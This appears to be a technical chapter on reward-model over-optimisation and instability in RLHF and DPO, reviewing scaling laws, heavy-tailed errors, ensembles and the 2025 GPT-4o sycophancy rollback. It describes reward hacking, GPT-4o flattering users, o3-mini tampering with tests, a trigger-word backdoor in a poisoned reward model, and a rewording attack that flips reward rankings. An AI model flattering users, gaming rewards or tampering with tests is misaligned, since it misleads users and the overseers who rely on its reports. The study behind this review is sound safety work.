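| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and would return to zero only at *d* = 5, or roughly 200 billion samples. With these values, a developer who draws 16 answers per question runs little risk of over-optimising.

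Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a maximum gain of 1.79 at *d* = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = 12.2.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

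Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the gold score began to fall later in optimisation. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

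Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Noise alone does not explain the decline

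If a proxy score equals the true reward plus independent random noise, selecting high scores selects partly for noise. When the reward and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. The expected gain in true reward is half the gain in score, but in this case more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward.

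Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, so some of the errors must have been something other than noise. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers are better throughout that range, a reward model can learn that length is always good, and a policy can then write answers so long that they are worse. On this reading, noise reduces *a*, and failures outside the training range produce *b*.

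Noise makes the score overstate how good the policy is, but a developer can allow for that by discounting the score. The second kind of error makes the score a poor guide to when to stop optimising.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model was itself trained on labels, so these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, not from what people want. Labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The gold model would learn that mistake, and a policy that exploited it would seem to improve. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

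The gold model and the proxies also belonged to the same GPT-3 family. Reward models inherit some preferences from their base models, so a bias common to both would not have counted as an error. Unlike people, the gold model labelled every pair consistently.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with models from different families. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold score best-of-n reached for each proxy with up to 8,192 samples.

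This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, that form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. Plain log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root of log *M* fit statistically significantly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

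Their theory explains why extra data buys so little. It treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction *p* of all answers relevant, and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. No method can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. With 30,000 comparisons and a *p* of 0.01, ln(2*Mp*) is 6.4 and the limit is 3.6σ, which a KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.2σ and make another 2.3 units of KL divergence useful.

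The independence assumption is strong, because real reward models are useful precisely when they generalise to answers that nobody labelled. The experiment is also confounded, because the proxies with more data saw more prompts and trained for more steps. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The variety of prompts could explain the effect of more data, but the number of steps probably doesn't. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the same data four times changed nothing, while four times as much data helped substantially.

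Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy; for reinforcement learning, they reweighted existing samples to approximate the best policy for each KL penalty. They also used no human labels, so the shape of the curve is well supported when a model judges the outputs, but much less so when people do.

### Low average error, high regret

In general, a reward model's low error on its training data does not guarantee that a policy optimised against it will have low regret. Regret is the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best available.

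Go back to the overrated answers, but make them one in a million instead of one in a thousand. A dataset of 30,000 pairs contains 60,000 answers, and 94% of the time none of them would be of this kind. The reward model could fit every label perfectly and still give these answers a 2. The formula for the best KL-regularised policy then shows what training would do:

| KL penalty weight, β | Share of answers that are overrated | Average true reward |
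|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same reward model. Cutting the penalty to a quarter turns a good policy into a worthless one, and nothing in the training data indicated that this would happen.

More labels would solve this problem, because a large enough dataset would include the overrated answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that even unlimited labels may not be enough when the reward model is misspecified. Suppose the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The reference policy's answers are mostly 100 to 300 words long. Longer answers are better within that range, but quality falls beyond it. With unlimited labels on these answers, the best fit rewards every extra word. Once the policy writes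 600 words, the best fit to its own answers would penalise extra words, but the reward model still rewards them because it was fitted to the reference policy's answers.

The developer fits the reward model's parameters to minimise the loss on the starting policy's answers, but each later update requires the parameters that minimise the loss on the current policy's answers. The two sets of parameters are the same at the first step but generally differ afterwards. A network that could represent people's true reward would not have this problem, because one setting of its parameters would be right for all answers.

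Theory also suggests a defence, which is to use a pessimistic reward model that scores each answer near the bottom of the range consistent with the labels. An answer unlike anything in the data then gets a low score. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on an ordinary reward-model fit can fail where one trained on a pessimistic model succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers well enough. To make a neural reward model pessimistic, a developer needs an estimate of its uncertainty, often from the disagreement among several reward models.

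### When errors defeat the KL penalty

In the table above, a β of 0.2 was enough to keep the policy safe. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty does not protect the policy against some errors. They write the score as the true value plus an error, and ask how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

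Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million answers. A policy that gives such an answer one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is only

$$0.001\times\left(\log\frac{0.001}{0.00000001}-1\right)\approx 0.01$$

With β at 0.5, the KL penalty would be 0.005, against a gain of 10, yet 99.9% of the answers are no better than before. If a policy exploits rarer and larger errors, it can keep the same gain while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

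Now suppose the chance of an error above *t* is e<sup>−t</sup>, which is light-tailed. To give an answer with an error above 10,000 one time in 1,000, a policy would need a KL divergence of about 10, because the reference policy almost never gives one. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty limits the damage when errors are light-tailed. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

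Much depends on the independence condition. In the one-in-a-thousand example, no error exceeds 2, so the errors are as light-tailed as they could be. The true reward still collapsed, because the reward model overrated only worthless answers. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured also suggests that it does.

To find out which case applies to language models, they examined scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very little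 reward for that much divergence.

The catastrophic case looks unlikely for these two models. The tests measured their scores rather than their errors, but a light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues are more concerned about future sources of reward, since many quantities in the world are heavy-tailed. Even then, their theorem proves only that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence exist, not that training would find them.

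### DPO over-optimises too

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

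For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small, most runs did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. In Gao's experiments with PPO, by contrast, the size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. In DPO, however, the policy is also the reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in Gao's experiments too.

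The loss function affected how much the policy over-optimised. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens. IPO, a related method, targets a gap of fixed size, and policies trained with it stayed closer to the reference policy. The largest model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The experiments therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but they don't show which formula describes the curve.

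Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the weakness in DPO's loss that Xu and colleagues described. The loss does not rule out policies that mostly write answers absent from the comparison data. Rafailov's team also trained small networks on a toy problem with a single labelled pair, and DPO and both related methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

In RLHF, an explicit reward model that overrates an unfamiliar answer does no harm until the policy writes that answer, and by then a KL penalty may limit the policy's shift towards it or a person may notice the error. With an implicit reward, overrating an answer is the same as making it more probable.

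Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics did not signal the decline. A penalty on long summaries changed where the decline occurred but did not prevent it.

These results do not show whether DPO over-optimises more or less than RLHF, because the two teams used different tasks, policies and judges. Gao's team used a gold reward model as the judge, and Rafailov's team used GPT-4.

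### What the remedies achieve

KL penalties, the standard remedy, helped less than expected in Gao's experiments. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty itself. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect as stopping earlier. At any distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, even without a penalty.

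If a penalty works like early stopping, a developer could instead stop training when true quality peaks. That point is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. Someone has to measure true quality at intervals, using people or a judge that the policy is not trained on. For DPO with a small β, the results of Rafailov's team imply checking several times during the first pass through the data.

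**Fresh labels.** The table with one overrated answer in a million shows why new labels can be so effective. The original dataset would probably contain no such answer, but after training with a β of 0.05 nearly everything the policy writes is one, so a handful of new comparisons would expose the mistake. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the gain becomes

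$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

With *a* at 1, *b* at 0.4 and *d* at 4.5, two rounds raise the calculated gain from 1.79 to about 3.0. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds. It also uses the formula close to the starting point, where the formula overestimates the gain. Taken literally, the formula would give unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

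There is less direct evidence on the effect of fresh labels. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, collecting new human labels during training improved summaries but made no difference on style tasks. On control problems, the repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reached good performance with substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But it also starts from a written reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh labels.

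**Off-policy correction.** Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit without new labels. They refit the reward model to the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here π is the current policy. If it has made the chosen answer three times as probable and the rejected one twice as probable, the pair gets six times the weight. In the length example, the few long answers in the original data would gain influence as the policy's answers grew longer, and the reward for extra words would shrink.

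The weights can become extreme. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as probable, and a pair of such answers would get a weight of about 17,000. A few pairs could then dominate the fit. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes the fit more stable but weakens the correction. The error guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove gets weaker in proportion to the largest weight, so it is weakest when the policy has moved furthest. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so they refit only after a set number of updates.

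They report that the method beat ordinary PPO, DPO and two related methods at summarising Reddit posts and on a chatbot task. But reweighting adds no information about what people prefer. It changes which errors a limited reward model makes, but it cannot correct the scores of kinds of answers that are missing from the labelled pairs.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit this behaviour, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

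OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. The earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

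This can happen even when the signals stay the same and only their weights change. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and users' ratings score it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 points lower. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher, so training now pushes the policy towards flattery.

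OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update because of the users' response.

This is only partly the failure that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, the policy moved away from what the judge, a gold model, scored highly, whereas in this trial the users were the judge and they approved. The ratings may have recorded users' immediate reactions accurately without reflecting what was good for them, and a gold model cannot reveal that kind of error. New labels of the same type would not have helped, and might have strengthened the tendency to agree with users, since audits have found that people's comparisons also favour agreement.

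OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also did not say whether the ratings trained a separate reward model or entered training in some other way. We therefore cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal and how much from reducing the weight of the signal that had opposed it.

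## How unstable are reward models and the policies trained on them?

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour more than its developers expected. People often call this kind of surprise instability, but the word covers four problems with different causes:

| What changes | What happens | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | Reward models trained on the same labels give different scores | The reward model |
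| Only the wording of an answer | A reward model reverses its ranking | The reward model |
| The rewards, by a small amount | The best policy changes a lot | The objective that the policy maximises |
| Only the random choices in a training run | The run diverges or ends in a worse policy | Mostly the optimiser |

A better optimiser would not make two reward models agree, and a perfect reward model would not stop a badly tuned run from diverging.

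### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the starting weights of its output layer and the order of the labelled pairs. Two runs with different random seeds can produce models that fit the labels equally well but score other answers differently.

Two papers from 2023 studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (gaining score by exploiting a reward model's errors) but do not eliminate it.

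Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward models disagree. They fitted ten reward models to the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and scored answers from RewardBench. The median variance of the ten scores for the same answer was above 3 in every category, a standard deviation of at least 1.7. Shifting the difference between two answers' scores by 1.7 would change a predicted preference from 50% to 85%.

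Some of this disagreement could be harmless, with scorers differing only by a constant added to every score for a prompt. Such a constant would cancel out in the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Banerjee and colleagues found that this difference also varied substantially between scorers, so constant shifts don't explain all of the disagreement.

However, the ten scorers shared one network. The team trained one reward model, froze its network, added nine output layers beside the original, and trained only these ten layers. With the network frozen, fitting an output layer is a convex problem, so layers with different starting weights should approach the same lowest loss if training lasts long enough. Here it lasted half a pass through the data. At their learning rate, about 2,000 steps can move each weight by only about 0.02 in total, so much of the scorers' disagreement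 may be left over from the random starting weights.

These scorers share internal features, which would also differ between ten separately trained networks. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how much complete reward models vary between seeds.

### The same answer in other words

A single reward model can also produce contradictory rankings. Razin, Lin and colleagues found that even ordinary paraphrases make explicit reward models less accurate. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines how often a deliberate search can find a rewording that reverses the model's ranking.

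The search starts from a pair of answers that the reward model ranks correctly. It calculates which words in each most affect the difference in score, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those points while trying to keep the meaning. This repeats until the ranking flips or 15 attempts have failed. In a simpler test, the team didn't rewrite the answers but added a warning to the better one (such as a note that it may be misleading) and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of these phrases.

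The table shows the results on harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, and how many flipped pairs the repair described below put back in the right order. Skywork and Beaver are public reward models, and other researchers deliberately trained the last model on some poisoned data.

| Reward model | Flipped by rewording | Of these, repaired | Flipped by added phrases | Of these, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
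| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 20.5% | 36.0% | 81.3% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 95.2% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 65.3% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned 7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 92.0% |

These are success rates for an attack, so they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase changes a ranking. Some of the changes also went beyond wording. In one example, the better answer, which advises someone who drinks to feel better, was rewritten to open with "Wow" and sound much chattier. A person might reasonably like that version less. A warning that an answer may be misleading is also new information, so lowering the score is not clearly a mistake. Raising the score of an answer that merely calls itself safe is harder to defend, but the test always added the warning and the endorsement together.

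The models may also have given the two responses in many pairs similar scores. Before any changes, the two Skywork models ranked only 62% and 64% of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly. On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, they ranked only 28% correctly, well below chance, and rewording then flipped more than 60% of those correct rankings. A reward model that gets so many pairs wrong probably gets some of the others right by a narrow margin, which is easy to reverse.

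Deliberate attacks are still relevant to training, because training also pushes a policy toward high-scoring wordings, though less directly and with a KL penalty limiting how far it can go. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) did not train any policies, but it cites Shen and colleagues (2023), who found that inconsistent reward models lead to worse policies after RLHF.

To study the reward model's internals, the team trained sparse autoencoders on its middle layers, then trained a classifier on the resulting features to tell reworded pairs from the originals. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate, compared with 50.9% for a similar classifier using the network's raw activations. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so the classifier had probably learned some of GPT-4o's style. It may also partly detect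 rewriting in general rather than the rewordings that cause errors, because it only had to separate flipped pairs from original text.

The repair in the table adds a learned correction to the reward model's score, based on the autoencoder's features. It reversed most of the flips caused by added phrases and hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench 2, but for most of the models it was much less effective at reversing flips caused by rewording.

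Another repair suppresses the 200 features that the alterations raise most. In the poisoned model, this restored 35.4% of the reworded pairs, but suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%. One possible explanation is that many pairs were close calls, so almost any disturbance would flip some of them back. The method worked much better on the poisoned model's backdoor, a trigger word that reversed 92.5% of its rankings. There, suppressing the chosen features restored 95.1% of the pairs, compared with 14.1% for random features. For the Qwen-based model, the version meant to fix rewording cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

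### The Policy Cliff

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that a small error in a reward model can cause a disproportionately large change in the policy.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.00 and answer B a score of 0.99. A policy that simply maximises the score always gives A. If another seed or a slight rewording swaps the two scores, the best policy always gives B, so a change of only 0.01 in each score moves all of the probability from A to B.

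The theorem covers the general case, in which several actions tie for best. At an exact tie, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any one of them the only best choice. Even a policy that divides its probability evenly among tied answers can change abruptly. With two tied answers, a tiny bonus for one of them moves half of the probability to that answer, and with ten it moves 90%.

The best achievable reward does not jump. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of the best policy changes by at most

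$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor. When the policy makes a single choice, γ is 0 and the limit is ε itself. In the example, someone who keeps giving A after the swap loses only 0.01 in reward. An answer that scores far below the best cannot suddenly become the best either, so the jumps happen only between answers with nearly equal scores.

A jump therefore matters only if the answers differ in some way that the reward leaves out. Xu gives the example of a reward that checks only the final answer to a problem. Sound reasoning and an invented justification then score the same if both reach the right answer, and a slight change in the reward could decide which one the policy learns. Developers can also use this effect on purpose, for example by adding a small length penalty to favour the shortest of several equally correct solutions.

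### How much of the theorem survives in practice?

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which removes the jump. With two answers and a reference policy that gives each of them half the time, the best policy gives A with probability σ((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β). Swapping the scores in the example then has these effects:

| KL penalty weight, β | Probability of A before the swap | After the swap |
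|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |

With the KL penalty, the best policy changes gradually as the reward difference between A and B changes, rather than switching abruptly from one to the other, and β sets how sharp the change is. If A and B score the same, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, whereas a policy that only maximises reward could choose either one.

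Xu proves a similar result for a bonus for varied output, which is equivalent to a KL penalty when the reference policy is uniform. If the bonus has weight α and no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

In the example, with α at 0.1 and a single choice, the limit is 0.05, almost exactly the size of the change from 0.525 to 0.475. The guarantee is much weaker when each token counts as a separate choice. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because the amount of probability that moves cannot exceed 1. Treating the whole answer as one choice avoids this problem.

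The theorem also compares the best policies for two rewards, but a training run may stop far from either. Razin, Wang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning is slow when a policy's answers have similar scores. If a policy gives A and B equally often, a gap of 0.01 produces a reward variance of only 0.000025, so training might end before the policy noticeably favours A. Some implementations rescale the scores for each prompt to a standard spread. A gap of 0.01 would then count as much as a gap of 1, and slow training would no longer keep small gaps from changing the policy.

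The empirical cases Xu reviews are only loosely connected to the theorem. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to cheat on coding tasks when the reward could not detect tampering with the tests, but not when it penalised tampering. The two rewards score cheating very differently, so the change in behaviour is not evidence of a cliff.

Large disagreements between reward models are probably a greater danger than exact ties. Scores within an ensemble can differ by far more than 0.01, and a KL penalty does not protect the policy from differences of that size. Suppose the model from one seed scores A above B by 1, and the model from another scores B above A by 1. With β at 0.1, the best policy for the first reward model gives A more than 99.99% of the time, and the best policy for the second gives it less than 0.01% of the time. β should therefore be large enough compared with the likely errors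 in the scores, whether or not any answers tie.

### Runs that go wrong during training

Training runs with the same reward model can also end very differently. Banerjee and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO, using the average of their ten scorers as the reward, and evaluated the policies with a larger reward model built on Llama 3 8B.

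The policies' rewards, as scored by the judge, averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and 29% of the runs ended below the starting policy. Every run used the same averaged score, so this spread must come from the randomness of training and the sampling of answers for the evaluation, not from differences between reward models. GPT-2 is very small, so larger policies may vary less, but a developer who ran this experiment once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward model.

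Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, trace much of the instability of RLHF to the single score that each answer receives. The simplest form of reinforcement learning updates the policy in the direction

$$\hat A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here *Â* is how much better than expected the answer scored, and *T* is its length in tokens. The same *Â* multiplies every term. If an otherwise good answer scores badly because of one wrong date, the update makes every word in it less probable, including the correct ones. Over many samples these mistakes tend to average out, since the correct words also appear in answers that score well. But each update is noisy, and longer answers make it noisier. If every token adds independent noise of the same size, an answer four times as long has twice the noise.

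PPO usually reduces this noise by training another network to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. That gives each token its own estimate of *Â*, but the estimates can be wrong too.

One response is to give each token its own reward. Chen and colleagues argue that this can backfire. People judge whole answers, and their labels are noisy, so dividing the score very finely can turn quirks of the reward model into strong signals about particular words. Their method divides it by sentence first:

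1. Replace each sentence with several alternatives and record how the reward model's score changes.
2. Use these changes to estimate how much each sentence influences the score and how far the sentences' influences point the same way.
3. Divide the score among the sentences using a bargaining formula that prevents one sentence from taking nearly all of it.
4. Divide each sentence's share among its tokens, using a small network that is trained along with the policy.

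If an answer scores 2 and the formula rates its two sentences at 3 and 1, the sentences receive 1.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 2. The reward model needs no retraining. Chen and colleagues report that training was more stable across several datasets and that results on human preferences remained competitive with those of other methods.

The method has two weaknesses. The shares are always positive, so a false sentence in an otherwise good answer gets less credit than the others but is never penalised. The shares also depend on how the score changes when sentences are replaced. The rewording experiments suggest that this change partly reflects word choice, which could make the shares unreliable if the reward model is sensitive to wording.

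DPO removes the reward model but still has the problem of assigning credit, because its labels also apply to whole answers. Offline DPO avoids the noise from sampling new answers during training, which might make its results more consistent. But Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge. Banerjee and colleagues trained only PPO policies, so their 80 runs do not show whether DPO would vary less. A fair test would run PPO and DPO many times on the same labels and compare the spread in quality.

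### What ensembles can reduce

The simplest way to use an ensemble of reward models is to average their scores. Averaging prevented the worst failures in the retraining experiments by McKinney and colleagues, but it helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each member's error in comparing two answers has a part of its own, with a variance of 4, and a part that all members share, with a variance of 1. The total variance for *m* members is

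$$1+\frac{4}{m}$$

One reward model has an error variance of 5. Averaging ten reduces it to 1.4 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04, but no number of models brings it below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Disagreement between the models reflects only their individual errors, so an uncertainty estimate based on it misses the shared error.

Variance-aware methods use that disagreement during training. The version that Banerjee and colleagues propose replaces the fixed weight on the KL penalty with a separate weight for each answer:

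$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\hat r(x,y)-v(x,y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *r̂* is the ensemble's average score and *v* is the variance of its members' scores. The more the members disagree about an answer, the larger the penalty for making it more probable. Suppose answer A has an average score of 2 and a variance of 4, while answer B has an average score of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, a policy trained with an ordinary KL penalty of weight 1 gives A 73% of the time. A policy trained with the variance-aware objective gives A only 28% of the time, because the members agree more closely about B.

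Banerjee and colleagues also give a formula for the best policy that divides each score by its variance. The formula cannot be right in general, because adding 10 to every score changes its answer whenever the variances differ, even though the best policy for this objective stays the same. The 28% comes from solving the objective directly.

A separate theorem, for a simplified version of the problem, shows that allowing for variance never increases the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one. The theorem assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent random noise that averages zero. In a simulation with three answers, the risk fell from 39% to 0.15%.

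The experiments with language models covered seven combinations of policy and reward, with 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware runs for each. The variance-aware method reduced the variance between runs by a factor of 2.5 to 9, but average quality did not differ significantly in any of the seven combinations. The share of runs that ended below the starting policy fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2, but only from 48% to 41% for Mistral 7B with Gemini 1.5 Flash supplying the rewards.

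Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. In six of the seven combinations, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for the aesthetic quality of a text. A range 10 points wide has a variance of about 8.3, so the penalty on that answer would be more than eight times as strong as in the ordinary PPO runs, which used a weight of 1. Any stronger penalty keeps policies closer to their common starting point, which makes them more alike.

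When the team narrowed the scoring scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the advantage in variance shrank from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to the more even variances, but the narrower scale also weakened the penalty. Comparing the method with an ordinary KL penalty of the same average strength would separate the two explanations.

These six combinations also could not test the method against shared errors. The training reward was a random number from the range, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the true reward, so the errors averaged zero by design. Only the GPT-2 experiment used a separate judge, which was another reward model.

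Real reward models share errors partly because they share base models and training data. Ensemble members built on the same base model can inherit its preferences, as the audits of Llama and Gemma showed, and the ten scorers here even shared a frozen network. Members trained on the same pairs have the same gaps in their data, and changing the random seed does not fill them. Using different base models and different samples of the labels for each member would expose more of these errors.

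Errors in how people label answers are harder to expose with an ensemble. If labellers tend to prefer flattery, every reward model in the ensemble can learn to overrate it. Suppose ten reward models all score a flattering answer about 1 point too high, and their scores differ by only 0.1. Averaging the scores leaves the error in place. Because the scores barely vary, a variance-aware objective also does little to stop the policy from making the flattering answer more probable.

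## When is a reward model worth training?

Developers have to choose a training method before they can see how good the policy will be. In theory the choice depends on whether the reward model or the policy is the more limited network, but that is hard to measure in advance. Other conditions are easier to check: whether a program can judge the answers, how many labels exist, how often the developer will use the reward model, whether anyone has to audit it, whether the budget covers new labels, and how far training will move the policy from its starting point.

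For a single model, DPO is a sensible default, so training a reward model needs a specific reason. DPO needs the same preference pairs as a reward model, but it doesn't require fitting a scorer or generating new answers. Lambert writes that developers still widely use DPO and its relatives, despite slightly weaker results, because they are simple and allow quick experiments with the data.

### Answers that a program can check

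Developers rarely need a reward model for maths problems with known answers or for code with tests. They can reward the policy whenever its answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes such rewards as easy to interpret, less prone to reward hacking and requiring few resources.

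A reward model can even lower performance on these tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In early experiments, including maths prompts in the reward-model stage lowered results on AIME25, a maths competition benchmark, by 2%. NVIDIA removed those prompts and used programs to score maths instead.

Building the checks takes work. For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai turned real software problems into more than 10,000 test environments in nine programming languages. The environments can also crash for reasons unrelated to the policy's code, so Z.ai recorded why each attempt failed and discarded failures caused by these crashes.

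A check also covers only what it tests. A badly written summary passes a 300-word limit as easily as a good one, and NVIDIA found that training on such checks alone made answers worse by human standards. For its models that reason before answering, it therefore combined the check with the reward model it already had:

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat r) & \text{if the answer follows the instructions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

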